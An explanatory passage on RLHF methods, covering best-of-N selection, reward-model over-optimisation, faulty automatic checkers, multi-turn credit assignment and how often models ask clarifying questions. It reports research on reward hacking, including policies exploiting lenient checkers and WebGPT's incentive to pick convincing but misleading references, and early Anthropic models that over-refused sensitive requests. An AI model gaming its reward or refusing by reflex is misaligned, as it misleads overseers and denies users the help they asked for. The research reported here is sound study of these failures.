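**Best-of-N selection** leaves the language model unchanged. The model writes $N$ responses, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. With $N=4$, the manager receives a confident guess 94% of the time, because that is how often at least one of the four responses is a confident guess. She receives a question only if all four responses are questions, which happens about once in 625 requests. Only the order of the scores matters, so these figures would be the same if the guess scored higher by 0.01 instead of 1.

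If no two responses tie, the divergence of best-of-N from the starting model is $\log N-(N-1)/N$. This gives 1.8 nats for $N=16$, 5.9 for $N=1{,}000$ and 10.0 for $N=60{,}000$. Every request requires writing and scoring $N$ responses, and each further nat takes nearly three times as many responses. Developers can avoid repeating this work by fine-tuning the model on the winning responses, which Lambert calls rejection sampling. In either case, the selected response can only be as good as the best one the model writes, and a larger $N$ gives the reward model more chances to pick a bad response that it overrates.

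### How far training can go before quality falls

Bai and colleagues found that the learned reward rose nearly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence for much of training. They reasoned that because the starting model had not been tuned for this reward, a small change in its probabilities should raise the reward roughly in proportion to the size of the change. The divergence is at its minimum of zero at the start, so it grows with the square of the change. Reward therefore grows with $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, and doubling the gain takes about four times the divergence.

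For a policy of the ideal form, the gain in reward is about $s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ as long as the change is small, where $s$ is the standard deviation of rewards among the starting model's responses. Plotted against $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, this is a line with slope $s\sqrt{2}$. In the sales example, $s$ is 0.39, which predicts a gain of 0.24, and the actual gain is 0.22. Bai and colleagues speculated that training might only concentrate the model on behaviours it already has along the straight part of the line, and that the model might learn new skills past that part.

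The straight line describes the learned reward, and people's opinion of the responses may not follow it. To check this, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, trained policies against one and scored them with the other. The two reward models gave similar scores until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used in training gave higher scores. Larger reward models were more robust. Both halves came from the same workers and collection process, so the reward models could share mistakes that this test would not detect.

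Over-optimisation was also visible in conversation. Earlier in the project, many of Anthropic's policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had trained too hard on harmlessness, where refusing was enough to score very well, and not hard enough on helpfulness.

Measuring the whole rise and fall with human raters would take a huge number of judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter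 policy against each small model, using either best-of-N sampling or PPO without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold score throughout.

The learned score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{PPO}}=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to $N=1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $N=60{,}000$.

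In both formulas, $a$ describes the early gain and $b$ the later decline. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at $d=a/2b$ with a height of $a^2/4b$, so halving $b$ doubles the height of the peak. Larger reward models had smaller values of $b$, and under PPO $a$ hardly depended on their size. Policies trained against larger reward models could therefore move further from the initial model before the gold score fell, and reached a higher peak. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons improved the gold score, but training on the same comparisons four times did not.

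A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, started with a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same divergence. Gao and colleagues had expected a more capable policy to exploit the reward model sooner. However, they tested only two policy sizes, and they warn that models able to manipulate the reward model deliberately might not follow this pattern.

They explain the curves with two kinds of error. Suppose the learned score is the true quality plus random noise that varies as much as the quality does. Then half of any gain in score is real and half is noise, so quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. Quality can fall only if the score goes wrong in some other way, most likely because the policy has begun writing text unlike anything in the comparisons. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, a reward model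 may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well past the length readers want.

Gao and colleagues found that changing the weight of the KL penalty did not change the gold score at a given KL divergence. The penalty only made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping training early would have done. They caution that this result may be sensitive to other training settings. They also found that divergence is a poor way to compare methods, because PPO diverges much further than best-of-N for the same gain. When they compared the two at equal learned scores, the methods looked similar, though PPO reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

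The experiment shows how a policy comes to exploit the gap between a reward model and its labels. It leaves out errors in the labels themselves, because the gold model that provides them is right by definition. With real raters, mistakes in judgment, such as undervaluing clarifying questions, add to the problem.

### More comparisons and fresher ones

Aouad and colleagues repeated the design in 2026 with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and asked how far a given amount of data lets a policy go. In their theory, the largest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

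$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the divergence allowed. If $K$ is well below $\log M$, the policy leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused. If it is well above, the extra divergence brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. Collecting more comparisons raises the limit, but slowly: going from 600 to 300,000 multiplies $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 1.4.

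Their measurements over that range fitted the predicted curve closely, but plain $\log M$ fitted nearly as well in several settings. They tested only best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates the ideal policy, so nobody yet knows whether the rule holds for PPO or for human raters.

The theory assumes that developers choose in advance which responses to compare. They can instead collect comparisons of the policy's latest responses, refit the reward model and train the policy again. Bai and colleagues tested this with two datasets of about 44,000 comparisons each. One contained only responses from early models, and the other was an even mixture that included responses from models already trained with RLHF. With all other settings the same, crowd workers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture, so including newer responses helped even though the dataset was no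 larger.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied four rounds of the process, again with a gold model in place of people. In the first round, the true score became negative once the divergence passed about 200 nats, but after later rounds it stayed positive. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. The best method fitted the reward model to the comparisons from all rounds and restarted the policy from the supervised model each time. Policies that continued from the previous round often couldn't recover from earlier over-optimisation. All these models were tiny by current standards (the policy had 410 million parameters), so the number of useful rounds may well differ for a commercial assistant.

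Fresh feedback also works less well if the policy has already dropped a behaviour. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) notes that the usual procedure relies on the policy's randomness to produce varied responses. In the sales example, 36% of random pairs contain at least one clarifying question before training, but only 8% do afterwards, so raters who wanted more questions would seldom have the chance to say so. Bai and colleagues saw the same risk and partly addressed it by collecting comparisons from several versions of the assistant at once.

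### Several reward models at once

If one reward model has a peculiar weakness, averaging its score with others should dilute it. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) lists the common ways to combine scores: take the mean, take the lowest, or take the mean and subtract a penalty for disagreement. The benefit depends on how similar the models' errors are. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from a standard formula for the error of an average. If $J$ reward models have errors of variance $\sigma^2$ and average correlation $c$, the variance of their mean error is

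$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\,c\right)$$

Averaging five independent models reduces the variance to a fifth of a single model's. If the correlation between models is 0.5, averaging five reduces it only to three fifths, and adding more models can't bring it below half.

Averaging the models' scores doesn't remove errors that all the models share, and a policy trained to get high scores can learn to exploit them. Penalizing disagreement doesn't help either, because shared errors produce none. Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can detect such errors from the scores alone, without some outside measure of quality. Five reward models fitted to the same raters' judgments would probably all underrate the clarifying question, and their agreement would look like evidence that the low score was correct.

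The experimental results are mixed. Wolf and colleagues found that averaging the reward models from successive rounds did not clearly improve on using the latest one when the models had 70 million parameters. At 160 million, averaging and taking the lowest score both did much better, and came close to the results of pooling all the data. Afrin and Shihab also report an earlier finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that ensembles help more when their members differ before reward-model training, though the members still share some errors.

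### Rewards from an automatic check

Verifiable rewards come from a program that checks answers instead of a reward model, but the program may be wrong. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) examined checkers for mathematics, code and tool calls (structured commands an assistant sends to other software, such as a sales database). Realistic bugs made the checkers accept families of wrong answers, and optimising against these checkers gave high reward but low correctness.

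In the ideal solution, if a checker gives a correct answer and a wrong one the same reward, both probabilities grow by the same factor, so wrong answers remain as rare relative to correct ones as they were before training. Real training may differ, according to *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), because it proceeds in small steps, often with little or no KL penalty, and because the same parameters produce the answers to every prompt, so an error that is rewarded on one prompt can spread to others. In the words of the paper's subtitle, sharing parameters "both suppresses and amplifies" the exploitation of a faulty checker.

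*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against deliberately damaged checkers, while an exact checker scored every response in the background. Training against one overly lenient checker lowered the policy's true reward in every repetition, significantly so in most, and the policy exploited another checker even more. When checkers judged only the final outcome, rewards reached their ceiling within a few steps, which left the policy with almost nothing to learn from.

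*Before the Model Learns the Bug* recommends trying to break a checker with many odd inputs before training starts, and comparing strict and lenient versions of it. These tests can find answers that the checker accepts but should reject under its own rules. But for the sales report, a program that compares the regional totals with the database would still accept correct gross figures when the manager wanted net ones.

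## Judging whole conversations and finding which turn mattered

The assistant could have avoided the mistake with the gross figures by asking the manager which kind she wanted. In a task with several turns, skipping such a question can spoil the result even when every response scores well.

Suppose the assistant has five turns to produce the sales report. In the first, it can write the page from gross figures or ask the manager whether she wants gross or net. If it writes the page, she spends the other four turns asking for a shorter opening, a chart, a clearer heading and a corrected typo, and the assistant does all of this well. If it asks, it queries the database in its second turn, tells her about the missing month in its third, writes the page in its fourth and makes a small correction in its fifth. A rater who scores each response as it appears will probably prefer a finished page to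 a question and find nothing wrong with the four revisions. But the figures on the page aren't labelled as gross, and the manager, who wanted net, may not notice until the regional heads do.

Suppose the final report is usable 40% of the time when the assistant starts writing immediately and 90% of the time when it asks a question first. If a usable report earns a reward of 1 and an unusable one earns 0, asking first earns 0.5 more on average. Under the single-turn rewards in the earlier example, which were 1.0 for a confident guess and 0 for a question, asking first earns a full point less.

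### Dividing one result among several turns

Credit assignment means working out which turns or actions earned or lost a reward given at the end. Let $x_h$ be the conversation up to the assistant's $h$-th turn, $y_h$ its response, and $R$ a conversation-level reward, here 1 for a usable report and 0 for an unusable one. The value of a response is the average final reward if the assistant gives that response and then carries on with its current policy $\pi$:

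$$Q^{\pi}(x_h,y_h)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[R\mid x_h,y_h\big]$$

As in PPO, the advantage comes from subtracting an average, here the average value of the policy's possible responses at that point. If the assistant asks a question 20% of the time and writes the page immediately 80% of the time, the average is 0.5, so asking has an advantage of +0.4 and writing immediately has an advantage of −0.1.

These numbers depend on what the assistant does afterwards. If it asked and then used gross figures anyway, the question would get no credit. The right credit for a turn therefore changes as training changes the policy.

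The same definition covers tool use, where the action may be a database query or a click on a link, and the reply comes from software. Users seldom see these actions, so it is even harder to tell from their opinion of the finished page which action helped.

The crudest method gives every turn the conversation's final reward. This is correct on average, because conversations with helpful turns end better, but a turn's effect can take many conversations to detect. If a turn raises the chance of success from 50% to 52%, a developer needs about 5,000 conversations with it and 5,000 without it before the difference reaches two standard errors.

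### One judgment for a whole browsing session

An early tool-using agent learned largely in this way. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. The model read a written summary of the current page and issued one command at a time, such as to search, follow a link, scroll, or quote a passage as a reference. When it stopped browsing, it wrote an answer from the passages it had quoted.

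People first gave about 6,000 demonstrations of how to use the browser. They then made about 21,500 comparisons, each time reading two answers to the same question, along with their references, and judging which was better. They did not judge individual searches or clicks. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scored the answer at the end of the session, and the only other signal was the KL penalty.

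The researchers noticed that writing the answer explained slightly more of the variation in score than browsing did, although it took far fewer steps. So after each session, they had the model write 15 more answers from the same references. Since the browsing was the same for all of these answers, any difference between their scores must come from the writing. The extra answers roughly doubled the efficiency of training.

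Human raters preferred the answers of the largest model trained with reinforcement learning to those of a model trained only on demonstrations 58% of the time. When the demonstration-trained model produced 64 answers and the best was selected, raters preferred the selected answer 68% of the time. Combining the two methods added little. Best-of-64 selection avoids credit assignment because it keeps a whole session without finding out what made it good. Nakano and colleagues suggest that choosing among finished sessions helps because the web is unpredictable, but they also suspect that reinforcement learning over-optimised the reward model more easily.

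When raters judge only the final answer, they don't supervise the search. The researchers point out that their procedure gives the model an incentive to pick references that raters will find convincing, even if these misrepresent the evidence. A rater who sees only the quoted passages can't tell what the model read and left out.

### Marking progress during the task

People can supply the missing detail themselves if they watch the whole task. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents in a simulated 3D house. A person asked a question or gave an instruction, such as "Take the tissue roll and put it on the bathtub", and the agent moved about, handled objects and replied in words. The agents had first learned by imitating human players.

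Raters watched recordings of five-minute episodes and marked moments when the agent moved closer to its goal or further from it. They made about 14 marks per episode, and more than five million in all. The researchers compared moments within the same episode and called the result an inter-temporal Bradley-Terry model. They had considered asking raters to compare two episodes, but episodes differed too much in their rooms, tasks and dialogue for people to compare.

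The model gives every moment $t$ a utility $U_t$, a score for how well the episode has gone so far. Training takes pairs of moments, $t_1$ before $t_2$, and applies a loss that depends on the marks between them:

$$\mathcal{L}=\begin{cases}-\log\sigma(U_{t_2}-U_{t_1}) & \text{if all the marks are positive}\\[2pt] -\log\sigma(U_{t_1}-U_{t_2}) & \text{if all the marks are negative}\\[2pt] C\,(U_{t_2}-U_{t_1})^2 & \text{if there are no marks}\end{cases}$$

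The first two lines are the usual loss for preference comparisons, with the later moment as the winner after a positive mark and the loser after a negative one. The third line, weighted by a constant $C$, keeps the utility steady while nothing notable happens. Training skips pairs of moments with both positive and negative marks between them.

The reward at each step is then the change in utility, $r_t=U_{t+1}-U_t$. Suppose the utility is 0 when the person asks for the tissue roll, 1.0 after the agent picks it up, 0.3 after the agent drops it, and 2.0 once it is on the bathtub. The rewards are +1.0, −0.7 and +1.7, which add up to the overall change of 2.0. An agent can't accumulate reward by repeatedly picking up and dropping the roll, as long as the utility returns to the same level each time.

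People also carried out the main evaluation live, giving each agent an average of 3.5 instructions in five minutes and reporting whether it had succeeded. The agent trained on the marks succeeded 89% of the time, significantly more often than the agent trained by imitation alone. Its success rate was 92% or 93% of the human players' rate (the paper gives both figures). Agents trained on hard-coded rewards for six simple tasks did well on those tasks but struggled with people's own requests.

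The improvement was larger for movement than for language, which may be partly due to the training set-up. The guidelines told raters to mark a relevant clarifying question, such as "The white or the red one?", as progress. But the agent practised with replayed recordings of people's instructions, which had no answers to questions the original agent never asked. The agent could get reward for asking such a question, but had no chance to learn how to use the answer.

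Raters are also more likely to mark progress that they can recognise at once. Abramson and colleagues warn that an agent may learn to avoid a step that raters usually mark as a mistake, even when that step is the only way to reach the goal.

### Comparing two complete conversations

A judge who compares two finished conversations doesn't have to recognise progress along the way. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) collect feedback this way because the value of a clarifying question depends on what follows it.

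The Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO) algorithm also does without the Bradley-Terry formula. It uses a model that takes two conversations and estimates the probability that the judge prefers the first. This model can represent preferences that no set of scores could, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The aim is a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

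To find this policy, MTPO makes the current policy $\pi_t$ compete with itself. At each turn of a conversation, the update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x_h)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x_h)^{\beta\eta}\;\pi_t(y\mid x_h)^{1-\beta\eta}\;\exp\big(\eta\,Q_t(x_h,y)\big)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. $Q_t(x_h,y)$ is the probability that a conversation which continues from response $y$ will beat a completely new conversation by the same policy, minus a KL penalty with weight $\beta$ for the remaining turns. In words, the new policy is a blend of the starting model and the current policy, tilted towards responses that lead to winning conversations.

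In the sales example, suppose the judge prefers a conversation that ends in a usable report and picks at random if both or neither do. The current policy succeeds half the time. A conversation that begins with the question beats one from the current policy with probability 0.70, and a conversation that begins with the immediate page does so with probability 0.45. If this is the first update and $\eta$ is 2, the odds of asking grow by a factor of $e^{2\times 0.25}$, or 1.65, so the assistant asks 29% of the time instead of 20%. As the policy improves, the conversations it is compared against improve too, so the comparisons become harder to win.

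Lang and colleagues prove that the exact version of this algorithm converges to the equilibrium. Their practical version estimates the values with a second network and leaves out one stabilising term.

The experiments used no human users or raters. In the main test, a teacher model had to explain a topic to a student model without knowing how the student preferred to learn. Both were language models. Google's Gemini Ultra supplied the preferences and judged the final comparisons. With a 770-million-parameter teacher, it chose the best version of MTPO over ordinary single-turn RLHF 72% of the time and over multi-turn RLHF 71% of the time. Multi-turn RLHF fits a Bradley-Terry reward model to the same kind of whole-conversation comparisons. It beat single-turn RLHF only 55% of the time at this size, but 82% of the time with a 3-billion-parameter teacher. The benefit of judging whole conversations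 may therefore depend on the size of the model.

One baseline continued the conversation to the end from each of two possible responses at a turn, then labelled the response that led to the better conversation as preferred. A smaller language model, used as the judge, preferred multi-turn RLHF to RLHF trained on these labels 59% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the continuations coming from an earlier policy, which made the labels wrong as the policy changed.

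In another test, the agent played a car dealer trying to get a high price. An agent trained only on which of two sales had gone better earned an average reward of 57.1, compared with 58.4 for one trained on the price itself. The comparisons were calculated from the prices, so they were much more consistent than a human judge's would be.

### Two continuations from the same point

The outdated continuations are an example of a more general mismatch. Developers often train a model to write the last turn of existing conversations, whose earlier turns came from some other model. In use, the model has to continue conversations it has itself shaped, including its own mistakes. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, addressed this with a method called REFUEL. (This is a different group from the one that measured over-optimisation with a "gold" reward model.)

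In REFUEL, the current policy talks to a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn. The policy then writes two responses, $y$ and $y'$, and the conversation continues separately from each one to the end, where a reward model scores it. Since the two conversations are identical up to that turn, the difference between their final rewards, $R-R'$, is an unbiased estimate of the difference in value between the two responses.

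The update makes the policy's own change in probabilities match this difference:

$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x_h)}{\pi_t(y\mid x_h)}-\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x_h)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x_h)}\right)-(R-R')\right)^{2}\right]$$

This uses the same rearrangement as DPO, so REFUEL doesn't need a separate value network.

Suppose one of the two responses asks the question and the other gives the page immediately. Asking leads to the better result in 54% of pairs, giving the page immediately does in 4%, and the results are equal in 42%. The difference for a single pair is 1, 0 or −1, but the average is 0.54 − 0.04 = 0.5, and a least-squares fit predicts the average. With $\eta = 1$, the update multiplies the odds of asking by $e^{0.5}$.

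In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-70B played the user and GPT-4 judged the results, again without human raters. All four policies started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and used the same kind of loss. The figures below are their win rates against that model, averaged over five turns.

| Earlier turns written by | Training on the last turn only | Training on any turn, scored at the end |
|---|---|---|
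| Another model, from a dataset | 51.5% | 54.2% |
| The current policy | 54.2% | 56.6% (REFUEL) |

Each change adds two to three points. With 500 test conversations, differences this small are not far above sampling error, but they appear in both rows and both columns. A version that trained on old responses as well as old conversations reached only 46.7%, worse than no training.

Gao and colleagues stress that their small model outperformed Llama-3.1-70B in long conversations. It did so in the fourth and fifth turns, where REFUEL won 57% and 59% of comparisons and the larger model won 53% and 55%. But the larger model won 70% in the first turn, compared with REFUEL's 55%, and had a higher average over all five turns, at 61.2%.

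### A critic that can see the answer

REFUEL has to finish two conversations to learn about one turn. If developers already know what the user wants, they can avoid this by giving that information to a model, which can then judge a turn without waiting for the conversation to end. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method based on this idea and a test called ColBench.

In ColBench's programming task, the assistant gets a short description of a Python function and has up to ten exchanges to find out the details. A language model plays the user, with access to a reference version of the code, and answers questions about it in ordinary language. At the end, the assistant's function must pass ten hidden unit tests. In the other task, the assistant designs a web page, and the user describes how each attempt differs from a target page that only the user can see. A program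 scores the result by its visual similarity to the target, and no human users or raters took part in either task.

GPT-4o solved 16.2% of the programming tasks when it had to answer at once and 40.4% when it could talk to the user. OpenAI's o1-mini, a model built for reasoning, solved only 30.3% when it could talk to the user, so being good at hard problems doesn't guarantee that a model can find out what the problem is.

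SWEET-RL first trains a critic, a language model $q$ that reads the conversation together with the hidden reference $c$. In the programming task, its score for a turn of $L$ tokens is the average log ratio between the critic's probabilities and those of its frozen starting version $q_0$:

$$A(x_h,y_h,c)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log\frac{q(y_h^{l}\mid x_h,y_h^{<l},c)}{q_0(y_h^{l}\mid x_h,y_h^{<l},c)}$$

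The training data are pairs of recorded conversations about the same task, one with a better final result than the other. The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss on the totals, with a scaling constant $\kappa$:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\Big(\kappa\sum_h A(x_h^{+},y_h^{+},c)-\kappa\sum_h A(x_h^{-},y_h^{-},c)\Big)$$

Each pair raises the scores of every turn in the better conversation, including useless ones. But useless turns occur in bad conversations too, so over many pairs the critic should give them less credit.

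In the second stage, the policy writes 16 possible responses at each turn of the recorded conversations. The critic ranks them, and the policy trains by DPO on pairs with one response from the top half and one from the bottom half. This stage requires no new conversations. The policy's input never includes $c$, so it has to learn to ask for the information it needs.

For example, if the reference code handles an empty list in an unusual way, the critic can rate a question about empty lists as useful. It may also give credit to an assistant that happens to guess the unusual behaviour. This should mostly average out, because the same guess will lose credit on tasks where it is wrong, and the policy can't tell which tasks those are without asking.

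| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Programming tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 22.4% |
| Imitating its successful conversations | 28.2% |
| DPO on pairs of whole conversations | 34.4% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% |
| SWEET-RL without the hidden reference | 31.2% |

SWEET-RL brought the small model level with GPT-4o on the programming task. When its critic didn't have the reference, it solved fewer tasks than plain DPO on whole conversations. Another version left out the division by $L$, and its responses kept getting shorter until it solved only 3.6% of tasks. The critic also needs a fair amount of data. With 3,000 recorded conversations, SWEET-RL did worse than plain DPO.

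The method needs a reference solution for every training task. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a real user may have only a general idea of the finished product. For the sales report, a developer could perhaps use earlier reports that managers accepted, though managers may have accepted some with mistakes.

### Learning turn rewards from the final score

More recent work tries to get rewards for individual turns without a reference. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how much labeling or sampling the older options require. One well-known project needed 800,000 human labels to judge the steps of mathematical solutions. Sampling many continuations from each step avoids the labels but takes eight to ten times as many samples.

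ITPO trains a second language model alongside the policy to predict the final reward. As in SWEET-RL, the prediction uses log ratios. ITPO adds up the log ratios of all the tokens in turn $k$ to get a turn score $m_k$, and trains the second model so that $\sigma(\sum_k m_k)$ comes close to $R$, the final reward on a scale from 0 to 1. The same approach already existed for single tokens, but their scores were erratic. Words such as "with" and "please" gained and lost credit from one training step to the next. The turn scores settled much sooner.

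The more successful version then divides the actual final reward in proportion to the exponentials of these scores:

$$r_k=R\cdot\frac{\exp(m_k/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(m_j/\tau)}$$

If the five turns of the sales conversation have scores of 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0 and the temperature $\tau$ is 1, the opening question gets 56% of the reward, the second turn 21%, and each of the others 8%. A very low temperature would give almost all the reward to the highest-scoring turn, and a very high one would divide it almost equally. The shares always add up to $R$, so an error in the scores can change how the reward is divided but not its total.

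Under this formula, even a harmful turn gets a small positive reward if the conversation ends well. GRPO and similar methods correct for this by comparing each turn with the same-numbered turn in other conversations that began with the same request. But the comparison is rough, because the third turn may be a question in one conversation and the final answer in another.

The researchers tested ITPO on mathematics tutoring, document writing and medical advice, using a 3-billion-parameter policy and a larger language model to simulate the user. Compared with giving every turn the final reward, ITPO raised tutoring accuracy from 29.1% to 32.5%. The paper reports this as a 34.4% improvement, but that figure is for a score that also subtracts a penalty for length, and the model's output had become less than half as long. Document writing improved from 37.4 to 44.8 on a measure of overlap with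 a target text, and medical advice from 65.1 to 69.2.

One of the baselines divided the reward among the turns at random. It did slightly better than the undivided reward in tutoring and writing and slightly worse in medical advice. This suggests that most of ITPO's gain came from crediting the right turns rather than simply from dividing the reward.

People were involved only in checking how ITPO assigned credit to turns. Three experts picked the best and worst turns in 32 conversations, and ITPO's turn scores matched 48 of their 64 choices, compared with 16 expected by chance. Gemini 3 Pro, asked to make the same choices, matched 58. A strong language-model judge might therefore assign credit better than ITPO does, but Wang and colleagues considered such judges too slow and expensive to use throughout training. They used a 14-billion-parameter model as a baseline judge, and it did worse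 than ITPO in most of their tests.

### Feedback, variance and cost

Since these experiments used different tasks and models, their results can't rank the methods, but the requirements of each method are easier to compare.

| Method | Feedback in the experiments | Variance of a turn's credit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | People compared final answers | High, because all browsing steps share one score | About 21,500 human comparisons |
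| Inter-temporal model | People marked progress and mistakes | Low near the marks | Over five million human marks |
| MTPO | A language model compared whole conversations | Reduced by a value network, which may be inaccurate | New conversations throughout training, and the extra network |
| REFUEL | A reward model scored whole conversations | No noise from earlier turns, but full noise from later ones | Two continuations for each turn studied |
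| SWEET-RL | A program scored the final work | Low, but the critic's mistakes are systematic | A reference solution for every task, and a critic |
| ITPO | A program or language model scored the result | Lower than for single tokens | New conversations throughout training, and a second model |

Estimating each turn's credit by sampling is noisy but correct on average. A learned critic's estimates are less noisy but may be consistently biased, and a policy can over-optimise against a critic just as it can against any other reward model.

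A developer can restart a simulated user from an earlier point in a conversation as often as needed, but a human user remembers what has already happened. A manager who has explained that she wants net figures, for example, can't forget having said so and react afresh to a different opening. REFUEL needs two independent continuations from the same point, so in practice it needs a simulated user, and its results are only as good as the simulation. SWEET-RL can learn from recorded conversations, which could come from real users if developers knew what each user had wanted. Learning from marks on recordings doesn't require that knowledge, but someone has to watch the recordings.

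## Learning when to ask the user a question

In the sales example so far, the assistant was right to open with a question because the manager's request left out something it needed. But many requests leave out nothing important. A manager who writes "net of returns, one page, for the regional heads" has already answered the obvious questions, and asking them anyway wastes her time. So an assistant has to learn when to ask as well as what to ask.

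Linguists use the term *common ground* for the knowledge and assumptions that people in a conversation share. People build it through conversational moves called grounding acts. "Do you mean net of returns?" is a clarification, because the speaker is checking what an earlier message meant. "Who will read the report?" is a follow-up question, because the speaker treats the earlier message as understood and wants more information. "I see, net figures" is an acknowledgement. Putting "O.K." in front of a question helps distinguish a clarification from a follow-up. "O.K., who will read the report?" sounds natural, but "O.K., do you mean net of returns?" sounds odd, because the speaker claims to have understood and then asks what was meant.

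### How often models check what people mean

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compared a model's use of grounding acts with people's. The researchers took 300 conversations between people, 100 each from emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity. For each message from the supporter, teacher or fundraiser, they gave GPT-3.5 the real conversation up to that point and had it write the message instead. They checked GPT-4's labelling of grounding acts against their own, then used it to label both versions. The table gives the percentage of messages that contained each act.

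| Setting | Follow-up (people / GPT-3.5) | Acknowledgement (people / GPT-3.5) | Clarification (people / GPT-3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 27.9 / 10.8 | 12.9 / 1.1 | 3.1 / 0 |
| English lessons | 12.0 / 11.6 | 16.6 / 5.7 | 3.8 / 0.6 |
| Charity appeals | 8.2 / 1.7 | 6.1 / 1.8 | 0.3 / 0 |

To summarise the gap, Shaikh and colleagues report that the model's messages were on average 77.5% less likely to contain a grounding act. That average includes a 64% drop for follow-up questions, although the rates in the table imply a drop of only about 50%.

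Frequency alone doesn't show whether a model uses these acts at the right times, so the researchers also measured whether it used each act at the same points as the person had. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa averaged about 0.11 for follow-up questions and acknowledgements, and almost exactly 0 for clarifications. In a similar test on the emotional-support conversations, kappa between people was about 0.38.

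To find out whether training contributes to the gap, the researchers trained an open model, Mistral 7B, in two stages and tested it at ten points in each. Supervised fine-tuning had no detectable effect on its agreement with people. During DPO, agreement on all three acts fell as training went on, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.89. The DPO model asked follow-up questions less often than the fine-tuned one (16% of messages against 20%), but used acknowledgements and clarifications more often. Overall, it used at least as many grounding acts, but used them less often where a person would have. In Llama models that other researchers had trained on human preferences, the rate of grounding acts fell by 7% with PPO and 12% with DPO, and agreement with people fell by about 40% with either method.

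One reason may be the preference data. In UltraFeedback, the machine-made dataset that the researchers used for DPO, 18.4% of rejected responses contained a question, compared with 13.8% of preferred ones.

Prompting a model to ask questions takes less work than retraining it, but gives imprecise control over when it asks them. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to clarify, follow up and acknowledge where appropriate, follow-up questions rose from 11% of its emotional-support messages to 42%, above the human rate of 28%. Its agreement with people on when to follow up improved from 0.12 to 0.26, but its agreement on when to clarify was slightly worse than chance.

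### What happens in real use

People comforting a stranger probably check their understanding more than an assistant needs to. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) studies logs of ordinary use from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI models, and from Microsoft's Bing Chat. It compares them with MultiWOZ, a dataset in which one person plays the assistant and helps another with tasks such as booking a hotel. GPT-4o-mini labelled the turns.

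The assistants over-answered in 45% of their turns, giving more than the user had reasonably asked for. People playing the assistant did this in 5% of theirs. Over-answering can take the place of a question. An assistant that reports both gross and net sales doesn't need to ask which the manager wants, but the manager has to read twice as much to find it.

The AI assistants asked for clarification in only 2% of their turns. The people playing the assistant in MultiWOZ asked at the same rate, so a low rate isn't a fault in itself. But users had to correct or reword their requests in about 23% of their messages to the AI assistants, compared with about 7% in MultiWOZ. This comparison is rough because the tasks in the datasets differ.

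One misunderstanding also tended to follow another. In WildChat, a turn had a 12% chance of signalling a misunderstanding at the start of a conversation and a 30% chance immediately after another such turn. Shaikh and colleagues describe this as compounding, although a difficult task could cause both misunderstandings without the first causing the second.

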